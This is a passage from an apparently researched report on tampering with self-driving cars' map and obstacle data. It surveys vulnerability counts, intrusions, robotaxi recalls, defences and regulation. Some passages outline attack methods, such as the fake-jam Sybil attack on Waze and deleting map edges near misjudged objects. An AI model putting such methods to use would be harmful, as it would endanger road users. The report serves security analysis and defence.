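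The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought the team's images showed a real sign. The attacker again changed only the scene, but the car created a false record that could last until it passed the poster. A false 5 km/h limit could make an automated car brake suddenly in front of other traffic. The tests checked only what the two cars displayed, not whether they slowed down.

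## Vulnerabilities and errors on record in deployed vehicles

Databases of software flaws, reports of break-ins and recall filings cover vehicles in ordinary use, sometimes thousands at once, whereas in a test researchers choose the vehicle, the road and the attack. Nobody compiles these records to track unauthorised changes to road-object data, so most of their evidence on the subject is indirect.

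### Reported flaws in connected-car software

In September 2026, the *Software Quality Journal* published *Mapping the landscape of software vulnerabilities in connected vehicles*, by Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. According to Öz (2026) in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*, the team collected 413 flaws in car-related software from the National Vulnerability Database, a public US catalogue, and checked them against other security sources. The records run from January 2022 to September 2024. The team sorted the flaws by software affected, severity and the stage of development at which each arose.

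External applications, such as phone apps, websites and cloud services, accounted for the largest share of the flaws, at 36.2% (about 150). Chip systems and embedded software followed with 23.5%, and telematics, the equipment that sends data about the car to its maker, with 14.8%. Hale (2026), in *Cloudy View of Auto’s Weak Spot*, reports that the external share had nearly tripled since the previous decade, which implies an earlier share of 12% or 13%. The external share still rose when the team applied the method of a study covering 2010 to 2019 to the newer records, so the increase isn't just a result of sorting the flaws differently.

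*Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car*, the University of Gothenburg's announcement of the study, slightly overstates the change when it describes a shift from the car's own computer systems to apps and cloud services. Almost two-thirds of the flaws were still in other categories. Part of the rise in app and cloud flaws may also reflect where researchers look, since they can examine an app without buying a car.

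Nordqvist (2026), in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, reports that about 45% of the flaws had a high severity rating. A flaw that exposes every owner's address can get such a rating without affecting how any car drives. Some weaknesses were very simple. Delaryd (2026), in *Uppkopplade bilar öppnar dörren för hackare*, quotes Basu as being surprised to find passwords unchanged since installation.

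Few of the 413 flaws are known to have been exploited. Most appeared in none of the sources on exploitation that the team checked, and the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities listed only 17 car-related flaws from the study period. According to Basu, the study can't establish what share of cars an attacker could break into.

The team also ran five scanning tools on 20 open-source projects that developers use in or for car software, and found 827 vulnerable libraries (ready-made pieces of code). As with Apollo's borrowed components, a vulnerable library in a project may never run in a car.

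Other counts give quite different totals. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) covers about 650 flaws, of which 321 (49.5%) lay outside the vehicle, including 245 in cloud platforms. Basu and Staron, two members of the Swedish team, had earlier counted 1,663 flaws for 2018 to September 2024 in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025). That is about 250 a year, compared with 150 a year in the newer study, although the periods overlap. The totals evidently depend heavily on which flaws a team counts as automotive, so they are poor evidence of whether cars are becoming safer.

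The growth in cloud flaws probably matters more for stored maps than for live obstacle lists, because carmakers deliver maps from servers. But a connected vehicle uses an average of 5.1 cloud platforms, according to *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*. Many of these presumably serve other purposes, such as charging or customer accounts, and the published shares don't separate map servers from the rest.

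### Intrusions into production cars and makers' servers

In the best-known intrusion, in 2015, security researchers remotely entered the infotainment system of a Jeep Cherokee, moved from there to other systems in the car, and took control of the steering, brakes and accelerator. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to install a software update. Because the researchers manipulated the controls directly, they did not need to falsify any data about the road.

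In June 2024, researchers led by Sam Curry found a flaw in Kia's web portal that let them take over the internet-connected features of Kia cars made after 2013. They could locate a car, unlock it, sound its horn and start its engine, but they couldn't reach its driving systems. Kia quickly fixed the portal.

A leak at Volkswagen exposed data from about 800,000 electric cars, including Audi, Seat and Skoda models. Hale reports that precise positions and owners' contact details were open on the Internet for several months through a cloud service that collected data from cars on the road. Ethical hackers found the leak after a tip from a whistleblower, and it became public in December 2024. The reports describe people being able to read the data, not change it.

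In July 2025, the security firm PCA Cyber Security disclosed PerfektBlue, a set of four flaws in Bluetooth software that many carmakers use. An attacker within Bluetooth range could run code on the infotainment unit, with at most one action by the user. PCA demonstrated the attack on units from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda. The software's supplier had sent its customers a patch in September 2024.

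| Intrusion | Starting point | Driving functions reached | Road-object data changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Infotainment | Steering, brakes and accelerator | None reported |
| Kia, 2024 | Web portal | None, though it could start the engine | None reported |
| Volkswagen, 2024 | Cloud service | None | None reported |
| PerfektBlue, 2025 | Bluetooth | None demonstrated | None demonstrated |

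Tencent Keen Security Lab came closer to changing road-object data when it hid a lane line from a Tesla's software. However, the lab already had full control of the car's Autopilot computer.

The Jeep case shows that an intruder can get from the entertainment system to the controls of a production car, at least in a design of that period. Basu warns that this could still happen where the barriers between the systems are too weak. An intruder on a map server probably could not steer or brake the car directly, so false data would be more useful to them.

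### False traffic in a live navigation service

A map service can also accept false data without a break-in. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, 2014) describes how a team at the Technion in Israel made the navigation app Waze show a traffic jam that didn't exist. Waze had more than 50 million users and calculated traffic speeds from the positions their phones reported. The team ran copies of the genuine app on a computer and gave them false positions. This is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker pretends to be many participants.

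The team first placed a group of stationary simulated drivers on a road, but Waze reported no congestion, perhaps because many real users open the app before they set off. Groups that moved slowly from the start also had no effect. The team concluded that Waze compared current speeds with earlier ones. Slow traffic was normal on the university campus where the experiment took place, so the simulated drivers had to establish a higher speed before slowing down.

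With that change, 15 simulated drivers were enough to make Waze mark the road as congested, with an average speed of 8 km/h. The false jam lasted for about 20 minutes after they stopped. Waze also changed its recommended route from one of 1.5 kilometres and 3 minutes to one of 1.6 kilometres and 4 minutes. The simulated drivers had first driven normally for several hours to earn a better reputation in the app. They did not need to behave more like people, since the attack also worked when they all started together and moved in the same way.

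False obstacle reports were easier to create but had less effect. A report appeared immediately on the maps of nearby users and stayed for about 20 minutes, or longer if other accounts confirmed it. It didn't change anyone's route, although Ben Sinai and colleagues thought drivers might slow down or choose another road. Waze also let users report closed roads and map errors, but the team didn't test those reports because the risk to real drivers was too great.

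A later study, *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015), produced the same kind of false jam and found that Waze re-routed a user in response without first requiring the user to accept the new route.

These experiments are the clearest evidence of false road data entering a service that the public was using. However, the data concerned traffic, and the result was a detour of about a minute, not speeding or a collision. The services may have changed a great deal since then. Requiring dozens of vehicles to report a change before it enters an HD map gives little protection if one person can imitate dozens of vehicles. A carmaker that accepts reports only from its own cars, each with its own credentials, would be much harder to deceive in this way than an app that anyone can install.

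### Robotaxi recalls

Accidental errors can partly show what an attack would do, because a planner responds to a false record in the same way whether the change was accidental or deliberate. In the United States, companies describe safety defects in recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. For robotaxis, a recall usually means a software update, which the cars may have received before the company files the report.

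| Recall | Event | Vehicles | False or missing data | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, June 2024 | Hit a pole | 672 | Road edge missing from the map; low damage score | New software and map |
| Zoox, May 2025 | Collided with a car | 270 | Wrong prediction of the other car's movement | New software |
| Waymo, May 2026 | Entered a flooded road | 3,791 | None identified; the car detected the water | Limits on where and when cars drive, partly through the map |
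| Waymo, June 2026 | Drove into motorway road works | 3,871 | Some road works not recognised | New software and operating changes |

The first recall is the clearest case of a wrong map contributing to a crash. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. Gizmodo reported that it was travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h). The car was empty and nobody was hurt.

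NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the surface on which the car could drive.
- The perception software gave the pole a low damage score, presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
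- No other object nearby would have made the car keep away.

The crash happened only because all four were true, so a correct road edge in the stored map or a correct damage score in the live record would have prevented it. An intruder who deleted road edges from the map would therefore have caused crashes only at poles where perception also made a mistake. An intruder who knew which objects perception tended to misjudge could delete the edges beside those objects.

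Waymo updated the software between 29 May and 3 June, and every affected car was using a corrected map by 6 June, 16 days after the crash. A company spokesperson told The Robot Report that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue". The recall covers versions going back to March 2022, so similar gaps in the map may have existed for up to two years before one contributed to a reported crash. An intruder's false entry could be just as hard to notice until a car reached it in conditions that made it dangerous.

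Zoox issued a recall after one of its robotaxis collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas in April 2025, without injuries. According to Stocktwits' *Amazon’s Zoox Recalls 270 Robotaxis After Crash In San Francisco*, the company found that its software, working from live data, could wrongly predict the movement of a vehicle that approached slowly from the side and then stopped. The robotaxi could therefore be at risk of a collision even if it had located the other car correctly. Zhang, Zhang and Mao's simulated attack targeted the same weakness by slightly shifting a car's position to produce a false prediction of its movement.

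False data is harder to separate from a bad decision in the road-works case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned road works. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to a failure to recognise the road works, to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both. One passenger said his car was going at 70 mph (113 km/h) in a construction lane (The Washington Times, 2026). The recall report describes no collision.

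Waymo restricted motorway driving, and all the affected cars had new software by 29 June. The software improved recognition of road works, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned road works. This suggests advance data about closures could have prevented some of the events, even when the cars misread the signs.

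The flood recall, by contrast, involved a poor response to correct data. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed down but kept going. Better protection of the object list would not have helped.

The temporary repair is more relevant to map security. On the day of the event, Waymo restricted where and when all the affected cars could drive, partly by changing their maps. A legitimate map change can therefore alter the behaviour of thousands of robotaxis within a day. An intruder with the same access could presumably remove such restrictions just as quickly, unless another check prevented it.

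The recalls cover only some of the incidents in which object data may have been wrong. According to WardsAuto, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in May 2024 after receiving 22 reports. The reports included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, and cases in which cars appeared to disobey traffic controls. A car that hits a chain may have failed to detect it, recorded it in the wrong place or planned badly around it, so the collision alone doesn't identify the cause.

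Accidental errors are imperfect evidence of what attacks could do. They occur at unplanned places and times, and most of them probably never coincide with the traffic situation that would make them dangerous. An attacker can wait for that situation, as Jha and colleagues' malware did. Deliberate changes could therefore probably cause more crashes than the same number of accidental errors. But the recalls do show that a gap in a stored map or a wrong forecast can contribute to a collision on real roads.

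### Why no tampering crash is on record

No company, regulator or court appears to have publicly attributed a crash to deliberate tampering with a self-driving vehicle's map or object data. The recall filings described here mention no attack, but they are not designed to rule one out. The cause field is blank in both of Waymo's 2026 filings and marked "not reported" in the 2024 one, although the defect descriptions partly explain the cause.

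A crash caused by tampering could easily look like an accident. If an intruder deleted a parked van from the object list for three seconds, the recording might show the van in the camera images but not in the list, just as it would after an ordinary detection failure. Jha and colleagues designed their malware to keep within the detector's normal errors for this reason. An altered map is easier to investigate if the company keeps old copies, since it can compare them with its own record of approved changes. However, an intruder who controls the server might be able to alter both the copies and the record.

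The amount of driving also limits what the absence of such crashes can establish. Suppose tampering crashes happen at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and investigators correctly identify a proportion p of them. The chance of finding none in n miles is

e^(−λnp)

This falls to 5% when λnp is about 3, so the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is

λ = 3/(np)

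Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. If investigators would recognise every crash caused by tampering, finding none over that distance is consistent with a rate of up to one per 67 million miles, or up to one per 6.7 million miles if they would recognise only one in ten. The true rate could be far lower, or zero.

Even this calculation overstates what the record shows, because attacks don't happen at a constant rate. Unlike a worn tyre, which fails more or less at random, an intruder acts when he has both a way in and a reason. Years without an attack on a map server would be little evidence of safety in the following month if someone had just found a flaw in it. One successful change could also affect many cars at once, so the crashes would not be independent.

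The lack of recorded attacks may be due to a lack of motive as much as to good security. Criminals already forge data inside production cars when it pays, and thieves have used a device sold on the dark web to imitate the signals that start a car. Falsifying a speed limit offers no comparable profit, though it might appeal to someone who wanted to blackmail a robotaxi company or cause harm for political reasons.

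Public databases also have gaps, because they contain only the flaws that researchers and companies find and disclose, whether by choice or obligation. VicOne's *2026 automotive cybersecurity report* puts 11% of car vulnerabilities outside CVE, the public numbering system on which most databases rely. VicOne sells security products for cars, so it has a commercial interest in emphasising unseen risks. Nobody can count undiscovered flaws. The Volkswagen leak lasted for months before a whistleblower revealed it.

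The absence of reported attacks is stronger evidence against large attacks than against small ones. Waymo's safety committee met the day after seven of the company's cars entered road works. A false map entry that sent dozens of cars through red lights would probably attract attention just as quickly, and investigators would look for a common cause. A single car braking too late for a van would give them much less reason to suspect an attack.

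## What protects the data and how well it works

Carmakers need to stop or detect false data before it causes a crash, because investigators may not recognise afterwards that tampering was the cause. They can sign data, limit which people and programs may write it, compare it with other sources, and monitor the vehicle so that it switches to a safer mode when something seems wrong, but none of these measures prevents every attack.

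### Signed map updates

A supplier can sign a whole map file before releasing it, much as AVGuardian signs single message fields. If someone changes a speed limit from 50 to 80 km/h during the download, the signature no longer matches and the car can reject the file.

A valid signature shows that the map file has not changed since the key holder signed it, but not that the speed limits in it are correct. If an intruder changes a limit in the supplier's database before the supplier signs the file, or steals the key and signs a false map, every car will accept it. *Reliable and safe HD maps for automated driving* (Kuhn, 2023), a presentation for the automotive software company Elektrobit, shows that map errors can arise during data collection, production, transmission and use in the car. A signature added at the end of production does not detect errors from the first two stages.

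A carmaker could add its own signature to a new map after comparing it with the old one or with survey data. An intruder would then have to deceive two organisations. But if the carmaker's server signs every file automatically, the second signature adds little protection.

Old maps are another weakness, because their signatures remain valid. An intruder who can't forge a new map could send last year's, which might lack a new 30 km/h zone. To prevent this, the car has to reject any map with a lower version number than the one it already has. With an expiry date, the car could also detect that someone was blocking updates, but it would then need a safe way to drive without a current map.

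A car that checks the map's signature only when it downloads the map would miss a later change to the stored copy. Checking again whenever the software loads the map would catch that change, unless the intruder controlled the checking program or altered the data in memory after the check.

### Control over who may write

On a map server, access control could let one employee propose a new speed limit but require another to publish it. Inside the car, it could allow only the perception software to publish obstacle data, so that a compromised music player couldn't add a false parked van.

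Access control would not stop an intruder who had taken over the perception software, because that software must be allowed to write the list of road objects. It also does not protect against sensor spoofing, and it usually leaves individual fields unprotected. AVGuardian's signatures partly address this last weakness.

Access control has no detection rate, but the number of programs that can change a record is a rough measure of how strong it is. If only one of Apollo 5.0's 20 modules could publish obstacles, an intruder would have to compromise that module or the data it receives. The restriction would protect less if all 20 modules ran on one computer.

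### What cross-checks can compare

A cross-check can catch a false value even if the value has a valid signature and comes from an authorised program. The software may compare a map with general rules about roads, readings from the car's sensors, or earlier observations.

*Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (2026) points out that an HD map has no perfect reference except the road itself, so its workflow checks new maps against built-in general rules. For example, a rule against sudden changes in lane width would probably have rejected the 5-metre lane that stopped the car in the Waseda simulation. But a speed limit changed from 50 to 80 km/h would not break such a rule on a road where 80 is plausible.

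Sensors can check map data only for things they can detect. Kuhn distinguishes detectable map attributes from undetectable ones, and notes that maps can hold information sensors cannot supply, such as which roads a carmaker has cleared for automated driving. If an intruder added a road to that list, a camera could not detect the change. Carmakers also use maps to support the sensors in snow, ice and fog, so this check is weakest when the car relies most on the map.

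Comparing new data with earlier observations helps most against sudden changes. If a parked van was 30 metres ahead a tenth of a second ago, it can't have vanished, so the software can keep it on its list of objects until the sensors show an empty space. If a fleet's cars have read a 50 km/h sign every day for a year, a map update that changes the limit to 80 is suspect. Gradual changes, such as those made by the RoboTack malware, are harder to detect.

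An attacker can also falsify the data that a stored map is checked against. In the infrared attacks by Hu and colleagues, removing a turn from the map a car builds as it drives lowered the mapping model's average precision by only 8 to 9 points, and making the turn appear early lowered it by 3 to 6. A car that checked its stored map against the falsified one might reject the stored map even though it was correct. If an intruder had also removed the turn from the stored map, the two maps would match and the check would not detect either change.

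### The LaneGuard test

In *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks* (2024), Sato, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, and the carmaker NIO measured how well their LaneGuard system detects attacks on Level 2 cars that follow lanes by camera. LaneGuard compares the detected lane with a public map to find attacks that falsify the lane, such as a specially designed dirty-looking patch on the road. The test used false live data and a correct map, but the same comparison could also reveal a false map when the live data is correct.

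LaneGuard takes the planned route from a public map, smooths it and turns it to match the car's direction of travel. Public maps usually give the centre of the road, not of each lane, so LaneGuard also shifts the route sideways until it passes through the car's position. It then calculates the area between the route and the detected lane centre over the next 20 metres:

δ = ∫₀²⁰ |r(x) − c(x)| dx

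r(x) and c(x) are the sideways positions of the route and the lane centre x metres ahead. LaneGuard raises an alarm if δ exceeds about 90 m², which corresponds to an average gap of 4.5 metres.

The team simulated attacks on 40 recorded drives, half on motorways and half on local roads. They attacked each drive twice, once to push the car left and once to push it right. They also tried two other references in place of a public map.

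| Reference | Attacks detected | Average gap under attack | Average gap without attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenStreetMap | 89% | 7.1 m | 1.4 m |
| Google Maps | 89% | 7.2 m | 1.7 m |
| Path recorded by a human driver | 85% | 7.1 m | 1.4 m |
| Path simulated from detected lanes | 76% | 7.1 m | 2.2 m |

The team chose the alarm threshold that worked best on these 80 attacks, so the detection rate for new attacks would probably be somewhat lower.

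LaneGuard had a false-alarm rate of 12% on 11,558 recordings of ordinary driving when OpenStreetMap was the reference. The team examined the first second of each recording, at 20 frames a second, and the 12% appears to be a share of frames, not of drives. The paper gives the number of frames as 231,160 in one place and 57,790 in another. The team also excluded slow driving, lane changes and turns at junctions, which might have caused more false alarms.

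Some false alarms occurred because satellite positioning matched the car to the wrong point on the road, so the route began to bend about 100 metres too early. Others occurred because the car was not pointing exactly along the road. Averaging several frames didn't help, probably because these errors persist from one frame to the next.

The researchers also ran LaneGuard in a car on a 2-kilometre stretch of motorway, where it raised no false alarms. When they added a typical attack's error to the detected lane, LaneGuard missed the error in only four separate frames, each lasting 0.05 seconds. But at about 120 km/h, one pass took a minute, which is far too short to establish a low false-alarm rate.

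LaneGuard also misses small errors. In the Waseda simulation, the largest measured shift in the driven path was 1.1 metres. A steady gap of that size gives a δ of 22 m², a quarter of the alarm threshold. The LaneGuard team notes that a slow, subtle attack would give the driver more time to take over, but a Level 4 vehicle may have no driver.

### False alarms across a fleet

A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 10 hours a day and making one check a minute, would make 600,000 checks a day. Multiplying that number by the false-alarm rate per check gives the expected number of daily false alarms.

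| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms per car per day | False alarms in the fleet per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% (LaneGuard) | 72 | 72,000 |
| 3% (reported for CAD, the check on shared obstacle data) | 18 | 18,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 600 |
| 0.005% | 0.03 | 30 |

At LaneGuard's false-alarm rate of 12%, each car would have a false alarm about every eight minutes. If an intruder attacked one car on a given day, the company would receive at most one genuine alarm among roughly 72,000 false ones. Limiting false alarms to one per car per month would require a rate of about 0.006%, some 2,000 times lower.

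LaneGuard makes 20 checks a second, or 720,000 per car in a 10-hour day, and would wrongly flag 86,400 of them. Many of those flagged frames would belong to the same error, so assuming one check a minute gives a more realistic estimate of separate alarms, though it is probably still too low.

If two checks fail independently, requiring them to agree would reduce false alarms but also detect fewer attacks. With LaneGuard's error rates, such a pair would raise a false alarm 1.4% of the time and detect 79% of attacks.

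The company can also check a stored map by comparing reports from different cars. Suppose 20 cars pass the same place and the company investigates if at least 10 of them raise an alarm. If the cars' errors were independent, a correct map would trigger an investigation about once in 28,000 times, while a map error that each car had an 89% chance of detecting would almost always trigger one. But an awkward bend might confuse every car in the same way, so the errors may not be independent. The first cars would also drive on the false map before the company had enough reports to investigate. This method is too slow to catch a van disappearing from one car's object list for three seconds.

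### Monitoring and fallback

After an alarm, monitoring software may reject one message, ignore a whole source, or put the car into a fallback. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the fallback in new UN rules for automated driving. If the system depends on a person to take over and that person is unavailable or does not respond, the car must enter a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state.

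As in Hutzler and colleagues' model, an attacker may find it easier to trigger the fallback than to bypass the monitor. Enough disagreement between the sensors could make the car stop. A more sensitive monitor misses less false data but makes this attack easier.

A graded response to conflicting data would give an attacker less to gain. If the map and camera disagree about the speed limit, the car could use the lower limit and keep driving. If they disagree about a lane edge, it could slow down until the sensors have a clearer view, and stop only if it can't find a safe path. An attacker could still slow traffic, but would find it harder to strand a whole fleet.

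Roberts describes two tools for this kind of protection. ADAssure uses data about the vehicle's movement to detect attacks on its control software. REACT selects an automatic response to an intrusion by estimating the cost and impact of each option. An extension to REACT also accounts for the vehicle's speed, since a response that is harmless in a car park, such as switching off a sensor, could be dangerous on a motorway.

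An attacker may be able to stop a vehicle without using false data. The new UN rules allow an operator to end automated driving remotely, according to a British proposal of April 2026 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The proposal warns that a vehicle could receive unauthorised requests if the operator came under attack. Checking maps and obstacles would not help, because the command would come through a legitimate channel.

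### Protections against each entry point

The table compares the protections at the main places where false data can enter.

| Entry point | Signatures | Access control | Cross-checks | Monitoring and fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map supplier or server | No help if the false map has a valid signature | Can require a second person's approval | Can catch errors that sensors can detect | Limits harm after an alarm |
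| Map download | Detect changes in transit | Little help | Extra protection if the signature check fails | Can keep the previous map |
| Stored copy in the car | Detect changes if the car checks again | Blocks programs without write permission | Can catch errors that sensors can detect | Can restore a trusted copy |
| Compromised module | No help if it signs its own false data | Limits which records it can change | Can catch conflicts with other data | May isolate the module |
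| Sensor spoofing | No help | No help | Work if another sensor is unaffected | Attacker may provoke a stop |
| Messages from other vehicles | Reject senders without valid credentials | Can keep outside reports separate from the car's own list | Work if a reliable sensor can see the place | Can ignore a suspect sender |

Against a compromised supplier or a spoofed sensor, cross-checks are the main defence, so their error rates matter most.

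### UN Regulations 155 and 156

Under a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals, UN Regulation 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity and Regulation 156 covers software updates. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records that 58 parties to the agreement were applying Regulation 155 in June 2023. In the EU, Regulation 155 has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. Regulation 156 has covered some new types in the EU since 2022 and all new types since July 2024. In Great Britain, Regulation 155 has applied to new types since 1 June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*.

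Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and protect against them. The assessment must include suppliers and connections to outside systems. Unlike ISO/SAE 21434, the regulation also lists protections for back-end servers. The version in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) doesn't mention HD maps or obstacle lists, but several of its listed threats could apply to them:

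| Attack on road-object data | Closest threat in the regulation | Protection it lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An employee changes a map on the server | Staff abusing their privileges | Security controls on the server |
| Someone changes the car's stored map remotely | Manipulation of data held in the vehicle | Access control |
| A false obstacle report from another car | Forged message between vehicles | Checks of authenticity and integrity |
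| One attacker imitates many cars | Sybil attack | Secure storage of cryptographic keys |
| A false obstacle message inside the car | Malicious internal message | Manufacturers should consider ways to detect it |
| A device on the camera cable alters images | Unauthorised hardware | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access |

Under the regulation, a vehicle "shall" verify the messages it receives from outside, but manufacturers only "should" consider ways to detect malicious messages inside it. The regulation also suggests comparing data from different sources as a possible defence against manipulated sensor or transmitted data. It lists sensor interference as a threat, but the protection it pairs with that threat is security for systems with remote access, which would do little against a laser aimed at a lidar.

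Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage risk, but approval doesn't prove that a vehicle resists tampering. The approval authority checks the manufacturer's documents and tests whether a sample of the documented protections is in place, focusing on the risks assessed as high. The manufacturer must also test whether the protections work, but the regulation sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate. If the manufacturer rated a false speed limit as a low risk, the authority might never test for one.

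This flexibility is useful because a fixed list of attacks would soon be out of date. The manufacturer must keep its risk assessment current, report to the authority at least once a year, and confirm that its protections still work. Its management certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it. These duties also cover cars no longer in production. In May 2026, Germany asked the UN working group what should happen to vehicle safety when a manufacturer goes out of business.

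A more immediate gap concerns fleet operators. According to the British proposal, Regulation 155 makes carmakers manage risks from suppliers but does not say how they should manage risks from operators, who are their customers. The proposal suggests that carmakers tell operators what security their workstations need.

Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates so as to "reasonably prevent" tampering and invalid updates. They must also protect an update before installation begins, and the car must be able to restore the old version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails. The 2021 text, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, does not specifically require a digital signature, though one would be an obvious way to meet the requirement.

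It is less clear whether every map download counts as an update. Regulation 156 defines software as including digital data, which could cover a stored map. But it defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, and the small pieces of map that a car constantly downloads may not fit that definition. Regulation 155 would still require protection for the messages and stored data. The UN has since amended Regulation 156, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) describes non-mandatory guidance on how manufacturers can show compliance through documents, presentations and audits.

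In June 2026, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum had approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. These include Regulation 185, which will cover automated driving itself but was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and gave countries six months to object, counted from the date of its notice. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) explains that the new rules, like Regulation 155, rely more on management systems, safety arguments and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

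### Chinese and US rules

In China, three binding standards took effect on 1 January 2026, according to SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity, Software Updates, and Automated Driving Data*, a notice from a European office that follows Chinese standards. The three cover vehicle cybersecurity, software updates and data recording for automated driving. The Standardization Administration of China's *Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity* (2024), or GB 44495-2024, combines requirements for a management system with technical requirements and test methods. IGARR's *China* (2025) reports that the authorities decided to add this standard to China's compulsory product certification.

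Testing a vehicle with specified methods gives more direct evidence about it than auditing its manufacturer. But a pass shows only that the vehicle resisted the attacks in the test. A test of encrypted connections, for example, would not show whether the planner rejects a false speed limit that arrives with a valid signature.

China's mandatory safety standard for driver-assistance systems applies from 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). One for Level 3 and Level 4 systems follows on 1 July 2027, according to AftermarketInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4*. In November 2026, China also published standards for roadside computers and vehicle-network security platforms, which could affect data from outside the car. Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving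 Standards* lists these as recommended, not mandatory.

The United States has not joined the 1958 agreement, so Regulations 155 and 156 do not bind carmakers there. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of seeking approval before sale. NHTSA published voluntary cybersecurity guidance in 2022. The agency can also require a recall when a vulnerability amounts to a safety defect, but this power usually matters only after someone has found the problem.

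A binding rule that the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025 restricts connected-car and automated-driving software with links to China or Russia from model year 2027, and some connected-car hardware from model year 2030. The rule might keep out a supplier that the government distrusts, but a vehicle that complies can still accept a false map from an approved supplier.
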